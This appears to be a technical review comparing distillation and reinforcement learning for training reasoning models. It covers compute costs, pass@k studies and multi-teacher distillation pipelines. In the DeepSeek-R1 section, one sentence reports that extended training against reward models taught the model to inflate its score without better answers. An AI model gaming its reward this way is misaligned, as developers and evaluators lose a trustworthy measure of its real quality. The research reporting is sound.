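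The replication confirms that on-policy distillation can add ten points quickly, but it isn't an independent test against reinforcement learning, because Thinking Machines used Qwen's figure of 17,920 GPU hours instead of running reinforcement learning itself. The 9- to 30-fold reduction in computation that it highlights is relative to further off-policy distillation. The researchers extrapolated from their 400,000 questions and estimated that off-policy distillation would need about 2 million to reach 70%. On-policy distillation took about 1.7 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, including the teacher's scoring. Fine-tuning on the additional solutions would take an estimated 1.5 × 10^21, about nine times as many, if the solutions already existed. Generating them with the teacher would bring the total to 4.9 × 10^21, about 30 times as many as on-policy distillation.

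Thinking Machines calculated the costs for a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used the finished Qwen3-8B, a model the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better than the larger one.

### Learning from 920 examples

A strong teacher can improve a large student with very little data. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 write one solution to each. They kept every solution, although about one in seven was wrong, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five passes over the set. They compared the resulting model with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning.

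| | Distilled from R1 | DAPO-32B | ORZ-32B | SimpleRL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 |
| AIME 2024 | 61.2% | 50.6% | 41.9% | 27.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 32.9% | 33.3% | 10.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0% | 48.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% |
| Average tokens per answer, AIME 2024 | 13,975 | 7,916 | 10,174 | 1,182 |

The base model scored 16.8% on the 2024 AIME. Fine-tuning took less than three hours on 16 GPUs, or under 48 GPU hours. Hu and colleagues estimate that a typical reinforcement learning run uses more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, or over 3,000 GPU hours.

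Some of that saving is lost when the distilled model is used. It was the most accurate of the four models and took by far the fewest resources to train, but it used more tokens per correct answer on the 2024 AIME than two of the other three. It used about 22,800, compared with 15,600 for DAPO-32B and 4,300 for SimpleRL-32B. These figures are average tokens divided by accuracy.

The study compares finished models, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the other choices each group made. DAPO-32B, for example, was trained only on questions with whole-number answers. On one MATH-500 problem, it worked out a fraction and then gave a whole number as its final answer. It scored 68.0% on that test overall, slightly below the base model's 70.1%. A better set of training questions might have avoided this.

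Hu and colleagues also looked at what the student had learned from so few examples. Its solutions, like R1's, contained many words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which were rare in the output of the base model and of DAPO-32B. When the researchers blocked these words, the student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about the same as DAPO-32B's. The student sometimes wrote similar remarks in Chinese instead. It had apparently learned to reconsider its work and try other approaches, not just to copy R1's vocabulary. This habit is probably useful only if the base model already has a good deal of mathematical knowledge.

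### Small students and long traces

Smaller students may gain less from long traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics questions. They compared long traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

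| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer, including two Llama models, did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The result fits what Strauss and colleagues suggest, that imitation pushes a small student towards reasoning it can't carry out.

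The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher, so only the smallest students did better with the small one. Some of the differences are also very small. Each student gave one answer per problem, and a single AIME problem moves the five-test average by 0.7 points, more than the 0.3-point difference for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student.

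The gap may also depend on the student's knowledge and the amount of training. Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap between long and short traces for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek trained one of its students, a specialised model of the same size, on about 100 times as many examples, and it scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME and 83.9% on MATH-500. Long traces can therefore work for very small models under some conditions.

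Mixing one long trace with every four short ones also helped the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, which averaged 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone.

### Other model families and other subjects

Most of these experiments used Qwen students. The main exception, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compared the two methods on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and got the opposite result. Both methods used the same mathematics questions and prompts for each model, and reinforcement learning produced the larger improvement in every case except Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

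The design differs from DeepSeek's in ways that favour reinforcement learning. Distillation used a single pass over the data, compared with two or three in DeepSeek's experiment and five in Hu and colleagues'. Many of the students were small, and the weaker ones trained on easier questions, which they could sometimes solve without help. Both methods also used the same questions, so distillation couldn't benefit from a larger or better-chosen set. The result shows that distillation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning on small models, and that the outcome depends on how much distillation training the student gets.

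The evidence is also mostly about mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Training methods can rank differently in other subjects. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, compared on-policy and off-policy distillation of Qwen3-8B-Base with similar amounts of computation. Each method scored higher on one of the two AIME mathematics contests, by less than three points. On-policy distillation had a larger lead on the other tests. It scored 48.8% against 42.2% on the set of science questions from which GPQA Diamond is drawn, and 66.5% against 55.4% on a sample from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

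These tests use short questions with known answers, so they don't show which method would work better for writing, or for long tasks in which a model uses software tools and receives the result only at the end.

### What the savings leave out

Qwen's 1,800 GPU hours do not include training the teacher. This omission is easier to see in a second experiment by Thinking Machines, whose researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps. Shorter attempts and smaller batches reduced computation further, and the researchers estimated that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. They also came close to the teacher's performance by training on 5,120 attempts at a single question.

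Thinking Machines explains the saving in computation by describing reinforcement learning as a search. Most of the computation goes into finding a strategy that works, and a student can learn that strategy without repeating the search. But this experiment needed the full reinforcement learning run before the distillation, so producing one good model this way took more computation than reinforcement learning alone.

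If a teacher costs T to train and has N students, and distilling each student costs D, then

full cost per student = T/N + D

Qwen reported 1,800 GPU hours for distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning. Suppose training the teacher had taken 50,000 GPU hours, a figure invented for illustration.

| | Teacher's share | Full cost per student | Reinforcement learning cost ÷ full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
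| Teacher treated as free | 0 | 1,800 | 10.0 |
| One student | 50,000 | 51,800 | 0.35 |
| Four students | 12,500 | 14,300 | 1.3 |
| Ten students | 5,000 | 6,800 | 2.6 |

Distillation would use almost three times as much compute as reinforcement learning for one student, but for ten students reinforcement learning would use 2.6 times as much as distillation. Distillation uses less compute once the number of students, N, is greater than T/(17,920 − 1,800), which here means from the fourth student onwards. This comparison understates the benefit of distillation in one respect, because Qwen's distilled student was also more accurate.

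DeepSeek put 147,000 GPU hours into R1. Divided among the six students it published, that is 24,500 hours each, which is more than Qwen used for reinforcement learning on its 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because the companies may have used different GPUs and trained students of different sizes, so it shows only that a student's share of the teacher's compute can be large enough to cancel the saving from distillation.

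A company that already has a strong model, or can download one, should ignore the resources used to train that teacher when choosing how to train its next student. But those resources should be counted in full when estimating what it would take to produce the same ability without an existing teacher.

Qwen's comparison also leaves out the off-policy distillation that both copies had before the experiment started. Including it would add the same number of GPU hours to both sides, which lowers the ratio. If that first stage had taken 2,000 GPU hours (another invented figure), the totals would be 19,920 for reinforcement learning and 3,800 for distillation, and distillation's advantage would fall from about ten times to about five.

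Thinking Machines fine-tuned its student to 60% before measuring a ninefold reduction in compute, which may partly explain why on-policy distillation needed so little. Zhang and colleagues started from a base model that had not been fine-tuned and scored 5.2% on the 2024 AIME. They found no comparable advantage over off-policy distillation in mathematics. On-policy distillation reached 44.2% with 1.8 × 10^20 operations, and off-policy distillation reached 41.7% with 2.2 × 10^20.

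Efficiency also depends on whether it is measured in operations or training time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, on-policy distillation used slightly fewer operations than off-policy distillation but took 148 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 57 hours. The on-policy student had to write new attempts throughout training, whereas the off-policy student used solutions from an existing public dataset. Zhang and colleagues cut the on-policy time to 53 hours, with almost no loss of accuracy, by stopping attempts early at first and gradually allowing longer ones.

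### Distillation first, reinforcement learning after

Developers can combine the two methods. DeepSeek noted that reinforcement learning could substantially improve its distilled models, but left that stage to other researchers. In Qwen's experiment, reinforcement learning raised an already distilled model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6%.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, tested which kind of distillation best prepares a model for reinforcement learning. They gave three copies of Qwen3-8B the same reinforcement learning. Before that, one copy had supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a teacher, another had on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and the third had no distillation. They repeated the experiment with Qwen models that can also read images. The table gives average scores on eight text tests and twenty image tests.

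| Preparation | Text, before RL | Text, after RL | Images, before RL | Images, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 51.9% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's solutions | 37.8% | 47.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0% | 59.2% | 60.7% | 63.0% |

On the text tests, the three copies were within 1.3 points of one another before reinforcement learning and almost 12 points apart afterwards. The copy with the highest score before reinforcement learning had the lowest score after it. On-policy distillation added more than seven points to the final result, although it had seemed to make almost no difference before reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the copy prepared with on-policy distillation rose from 24.2% to 57.7%, while the unprepared model rose from 24.9% to 47.4%.

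On the image tests, the scores before reinforcement learning were misleading in a different way. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions lowered the average by almost six points, but after reinforcement learning the fine-tuned copy was only 0.4 points behind the unprepared one. The advantage of on-policy distillation was also much smaller on these tests, at 1.3 points. Dong and colleagues suggest this is partly because the reinforcement learning used mainly mathematics questions, while the image tests covered many other skills.

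The prepared copies had an extra stage of training, so the experiment doesn't show that preparation is the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Extra training alone can't explain the gains, though, because fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions also added a stage, and the text model did worse with it than with no preparation.

Pass@k did not predict the difference either. On a sample of training questions, the unprepared text model had a pass@64 of 80.4% and the one prepared with on-policy distillation had 80.0%. Dong and colleagues propose that the variety of a model's output matters more. Fine-tuning made the student's choices much more predictable at words that affect the direction of the reasoning, while on-policy distillation brought its probabilities closer to the teacher's and kept several choices likely. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, so the explanation is plausible,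 but the researchers did not test it by changing variety alone.

In the image experiment, reinforcement learning reversed the ranking of two distillation objectives. Before it, the student trained by on-policy distillation with reverse KL scored 60.7%, compared with 60.2% for the student distilled with forward KL. After it, the forward KL student led by 64.9% to 63.0%, although both had started reinforcement learning with the same pass@64.

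A test of a student partway through training is therefore a poor guide to the finished model. A developer who picks the highest-scoring checkpoint for further training may discard the one that would have ended up best. A low score at that stage is also weak evidence that the finished model will lack a dangerous ability. The same problem arises with models that anyone can download, since other people can train them further. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter checkpoint gained 19 points on the 2024 AIME from 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

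Dong and colleagues recommend judging a distillation method by the student's performance after reinforcement learning. This test is more reliable, but it requires a reinforcement learning run for every candidate. In Qwen's comparison, the reinforcement learning stage took 17,920 GPU hours.

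## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

Reinforcement learning raises the share of problems a model gets right on one attempt (pass@1). The model may have become able to solve problems it never could before, or it may now consistently solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem before and after training, and compare pass@1 with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

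The two measures can move in opposite directions, as an invented example with two problems shows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Success rate on problem 2 | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@20 | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Average pass@100 | 93.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model is more than eight times as accurate on a single attempt. But it can no longer solve the second problem, so its average cannot exceed 50% however many attempts it gets, and the untrained model has the higher average from 21 attempts onwards. If training had left a success rate of 0.1% on the second problem, pass@100 would still be only 55%, but the model would almost certainly solve both problems in 10,000 attempts.

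### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. They made 128 attempts at each problem on most tests and 1,024 on the smallest ones, including the AIME. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

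The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models had not. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a list of results on programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it at several points during training.

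| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. However, three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared did not lower pass@256, finishing level with the starting model or at most 0.6 points above it.

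A trained model's attempts are more alike than the starting model's, which could explain why extra attempts help it less. Yue and colleagues tested this by sampling the trained model's tokens more randomly, until its output was as varied as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so lost variety is only part of the explanation.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its starting model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use those it already has.

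### Why the hardest problems can get worse

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked for the cause of this difference. They call pass@1 a model's accuracy and pass@256 its capability. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2%, while capability went from 97.2% to 97.0%. The starting model already solved all but 14 of the 500 problems at least once, so capability had little room to rise on this test.

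Kim and colleagues grouped individual problems by how many of 256 attempts the starting model got right. Of the 78 problems with 65 to 128 correct attempts, 83% moved into a higher group after training. Of the 18 problems with one to four correct attempts, 11 stayed in the same group and three dropped to zero correct attempts.

One possible explanation is how GRPO treats groups with no correct attempts. When a model succeeds in 4 of 256 attempts at a problem, a group of eight contains no correct attempt about 88% of the time, and the problem then has no effect on the update. Easier problems in the same batch still change the parameters, which can make the correct solution to the harder problem even less likely.

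Kim and colleagues also found evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make a model repeat its earlier successes. They trained the starting model on its own correct solutions, which raised its accuracy on new questions by only 0.8 points, to 63.4%. Training it instead on correct solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to that model's 74.8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning produced solutions of a quality that the starting model's output lacked. The results also fit a weaker explanation, in which the starting model did write such solutions, but too rarely for them to make up much of its own training set.

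To find out what distillation adds, Kim and colleagues compared two student models built from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. One was DeepSeek's student, trained on about 800,000 examples. They trained the other on solutions by QwQ-32B, using only questions that the starting model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Limiting the questions this way was meant to transfer the teacher's way of reasoning without any new knowledge.

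DeepSeek's student had a pass@256 of 70.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 56.7% for the starting model, which had the same score after 512 attempts. The second student was more accurate than the starting model on a single attempt, but this advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Of the 18 hard problems that the starting model had solved one to four times, the second student failed every attempt on seven, compared with two for DeepSeek's student.

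Kim and colleagues infer that distillation extends capability only when it supplies new knowledge. But the two students also differed greatly in the amount of training. The second had at most 30,000 solutions to learn from, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new knowledge from the effect of more training. It does show that distillation can narrow a model's range in the same way as reinforcement learning.

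### Longer training

Researchers on NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and that the runs in earlier studies were too short and too concentrated on subjects the models already knew well. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models were trained, which took about 16,000 GPU hours. The researchers started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student and used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model, which let the model move further from its starting point.

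The average score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from correcting the format of answers, which adds no reasoning ability. The starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of markup, even on easy arithmetic, and the checker rejected them.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested two ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. It compared the results problem by problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Four of the study's eight authors had also worked on *Scaling Up RL*.

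| | ProRL v1 | ProRL v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before and after training | 2,400 | 2,388 |
| Solved only after training | 36 | 48 |
| Solved only before training | 163 | 175 |
| Never solved | 805 | 793 |

Both models lost several times as many problems as they gained. Random variation would produce some gains and losses, but it doesn't readily explain such an imbalance. The gains were mainly where the ProRL researchers expected them. Of the 48 problems that only v2 solved, 39 were outside mathematics, although v2 also lost 113 non-mathematics problems.

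Results varied widely between puzzles. In one, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. On a hard version, the starting model solved 12% of problems in one attempt and ProRL solved 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts on three other kinds of puzzle, including colouring networks of 20 points. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4% to 40%. Prolonged training can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve on particular tasks while reducing it across a broad set.

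### Lucky guesses and thousands of attempts

All these comparisons treat one correct answer in hundreds or thousands of attempts as a sign of ability. On the AIME, it may just be luck. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would solve about 64% of problems within 1,024 attempts and virtually all of them within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report AIME 2024 scores of 93.3% for the starting model and 83.3% for ProRL v1 at 8,192 attempts, both lower than random guessing would achieve. Language models don't guess uniformly, so this doesn't prove that their correct answers were lucky, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

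Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. On a school mathematics test, the starting and trained models each solved 25 problems on which their accuracy was below 5%. The starting model produced at least one sound trace for 24 of them, and the trained model did so for 23. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the starting model had a sound trace for five and the trained model for four. The pass@k curves on the filtered set still followed the earlier pattern, and so did those for programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

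These checks make it hard to dismiss the starting models' rare successes as guesses. They are much weaker evidence that the starting models can solve more problems than the trained ones, because the hand-checked results differ by only one problem each. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of the dispute that researchers who score the reasoning as well as the answer have sometimes reached conclusions more favourable to reinforcement learning.

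A language model gives every possible token some probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually write any solution. Saying that a model "can solve" a problem is therefore meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited. Yue and colleagues argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical, and say they use pass@k to find the boundary of a model's ability, not to predict how useful it will be. Kim and colleagues state the limit as a success rate. If 256 independent attempts all fail, the true rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. For most users, a 1% success rate is as useless as 0%, but the difference matters to someone who can check answers automatically or train the model further.

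### Results from 2026

The token budget complicates the comparison of single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including ProRL v2, with the reasoning models they were trained from, giving each model eight attempts per problem. It divided the change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the budget more often, being right more often after finishing, and what it calls reach. Reach counts a model's successes on problems where the other model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and subtracts the starting model's total from the trained model's.

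At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where training had helped a model finish and score higher within 4,000 tokens, the starting models averaged 44% and the trained models 68%. The starting models reached 80% on the same problems when given 64,000 tokens, so the tight budget had greatly understated their ability.

When each starting model and its trained version had the budget used in the trained model's training, the average gain on physics problems was 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach added no more than 2.1 points for any model on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. In other cases, the difference between the models disappeared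 when they tried again or came from the form of the answer, leaving only five problems that the trained model alone had solved.

Yang's definition of reach is strict, because a starting model doesn't count as having failed a problem if it runs out of tokens on even one attempt. If every problem the starting model never solved counted as a failure, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points at its 8,000-token budget. Four of the five models with 7 billion parameters or more showed more reach on physics than any smaller model. However, most of the 32-billion-parameter model's physics reach came from the answer checker, and a more lenient checker reduced it from 1.3 points to 0.4. Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with model size.

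Smaller studies mostly agree with Yue and colleagues that the trained model's advantage shrinks as k grows. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning had a clear advantage on factual questions up to 64 attempts, but that this advantage narrowed towards 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence because it equals one problem in 30.

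Cai and colleagues tested a way to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 points. In their own method, the model attempted each training problem 256 times, and they picked 20 problems that it solved very rarely or not at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those 20 and then applied reinforcement learning, repeating the cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. A small number of teacher solutions can thus help substantially, but because the method relied on a teacher, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's range.

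The best evidence that training adds abilities comes from long tasks with tools. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching collections of documents. After three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16. In a related experiment, the trained model partly solved 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed 16 times, although the researchers had excluded those questions from training. No question went from always solved to never solved. The trained model also found 37% more distinct documents on one test, so its searches had become more varied.

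But sixteen attempts are too few to settle the matter. In the two-problem example above, the trained model still leads by 50% to 42% at k = 16, although it can no longer solve one of the problems. A question that a model fails 16 times can also have a true success rate of up to about 17%, so even without training, the model would have solved some of these questions at least once in a second set of attempts. Agents may still differ from models that write a single answer, because a search returns information that was not in the model. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning add new abilities.

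Theory gives reasons for caution about whether training adds abilities, but does not rule it out. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a method that learns only from final-answer rewards may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on its starting model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its present ability. The later results fit that view. For mathematics and science questions with a single answer, most of the measured gain is in reliability, at least in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The question is still open for agents and much larger models.

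### What pass@1 and pass@k tell an evaluator

Pass@1 estimates how often a model's first answer will be correct under the test's token budget and answer format. Evaluators can't tell from it why one model scores higher than another. The higher-scoring model may know more, make fewer mistakes, or more often finish within the token budget or follow the answer format.

Pass@k matters most to someone who can recognise a correct answer, but it can also reveal an ability that looks weak or absent at pass@1. ProRL's starting model solved 12% of the hard colouring problems at pass@1, and a developer who saw only that score might not have expected training to raise it to 96%. But even before training, the model could solve every problem within 2,048 attempts. Pass@k is less useful for predicting how much training will add, as the text models of Dong and colleagues showed.

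If a model fails every attempt, that result also means little without the number of attempts. With 95% confidence, eight failures rule out only success rates above 31%, while 1,024 rule out rates above 0.3%. This difference matters when an evaluator wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Averages of either kind can hide which problems a model solves. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the starting and trained models each solved 12 problems, but only 10 were the same. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the number of correct attempts on each problem. Readers can then calculate pass@1, pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts made, and which problems the model gained or lost after training.

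## How large open-weight models combine the two methods

Developers of large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually combine reinforcement learning and distillation. DeepSeek used distillation to pass solutions from one version of a model to the next when making R1. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merging their skills into one model by on-policy distillation.

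### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. The model was good at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general questions because its reinforcement learning used only reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 by starting again from the same base model and training it in four stages.

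In the first stage, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions to thousands of questions, and annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on this small "cold-start" set gave the model a readable style but left it much less accurate at mathematics than R1-Zero.

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to recover the lost accuracy. It added a reward for the proportion of words in the trace that were in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the traces easier to read.

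Next, the model from the previous stage generated several solutions to each of many questions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. To broaden the model's abilities, DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, then fine-tuned on the combined set. It used the same set to train its smaller student models. The reasoning part of this stage was off-policy distillation, with an earlier version of the same model as the teacher.

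DeepSeek's final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. A simple program can't check whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek trained reward models to score answers instead. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them tended to teach the model to raise its score without giving better answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
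|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers a judge model prefers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

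The four stages made R1 far more useful than R1-Zero, but not clearly better at reasoning. R1 was about two points ahead on the AIME, and R1-Zero was ahead by four points on GPQA Diamond and nine on the Chinese olympiad. Each stage builds on the one before, so the table can't show how R1 would have turned out if DeepSeek had skipped a stage.

### Training specialists and merging them

Training a model in one subject can also undo its progress in another. In mixed reinforcement learning, developers train the model on all subjects together, and the subjects can interfere with one another. In cascaded training, they train it on one subject at a time, and it may lose early skills during later stages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reported that later stages rarely lowered scores in earlier subjects. However, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that scores drifted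 as they added more kinds of task, so they inserted a distillation stage to restore them.

That stage used multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer first prepares a teacher for each subject, such as mathematics or software, usually by reinforcement learning. A single student then attempts questions from all the subjects, and the teacher for each question's subject scores every token of the student's attempt. The student learns from these scores by the same reverse KL objective as in ordinary on-policy distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists five large models whose developers have adopted the method, namely Kimi K3 and the four compared here.

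| Model | Student's starting point | Teachers | Place of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | Model after general fine-tuning | Specialists, plus the student itself in some subjects | Last stage |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Model after three rounds of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints from the ends of earlier stages | Last stage |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (NVIDIA) | Model after two rounds of reinforcement learning | Three earlier or parallel checkpoints | Middle, with four more rounds to follow |
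| DeepSeek-V4 | Not named in DeepSeek's account of the pipeline | More than ten specialists | After specialist training, in place of mixed reinforcement learning |

Xiaomi and DeepSeek use distillation to give one model skills that were previously spread across several. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi trained separate teachers for subjects such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety. It trained the student using the teachers' scores plus an ordinary reward for correct results, so the teachers didn't set a strict upper limit on what the student could learn.

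DeepSeek makes each specialist by fine-tuning the base model on one subject and then applying GRPO. It also trains separate specialists for the model's different effort settings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek calculates the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary because it found that the usual shortcut, which uses only the token the student generated, often made training unstable. With more than ten teachers and over 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, storing all the teachers' probabilities would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities as needed.

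Z.ai and NVIDIA use distillation mainly to recover skills that their models have lost. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks (long tasks that require tools), and then for general conversation. The last stage, which *GLM-5* (2026) calls cross-stage distillation, used checkpoints from the ends of earlier stages as teachers to restore skills the model had lost. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as a memory of an earlier stage, not simply a stronger model.

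NVIDIA's mathematics teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues had noticed that some reinforcement learning made reasoning traces shorter and less varied, which could hurt performance in mathematics. Another teacher had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. The last teacher came from the two rounds of reinforcement learning that the student had just completed, one on following instructions and one on a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output.

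The distillation stage took only 40 to 50 steps of 512 attempts each, or at most about 25,600 attempts. The two earlier rounds took about 250 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 128 questions per step, or about 512,000 attempts. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues raised the score on a set of difficult user requests from 71.5% to 85.5% with 52 steps of distillation, while 160 steps of RLHF reached 80.7%. But the 52 steps don't include the RLHF that the teacher had already gone through.

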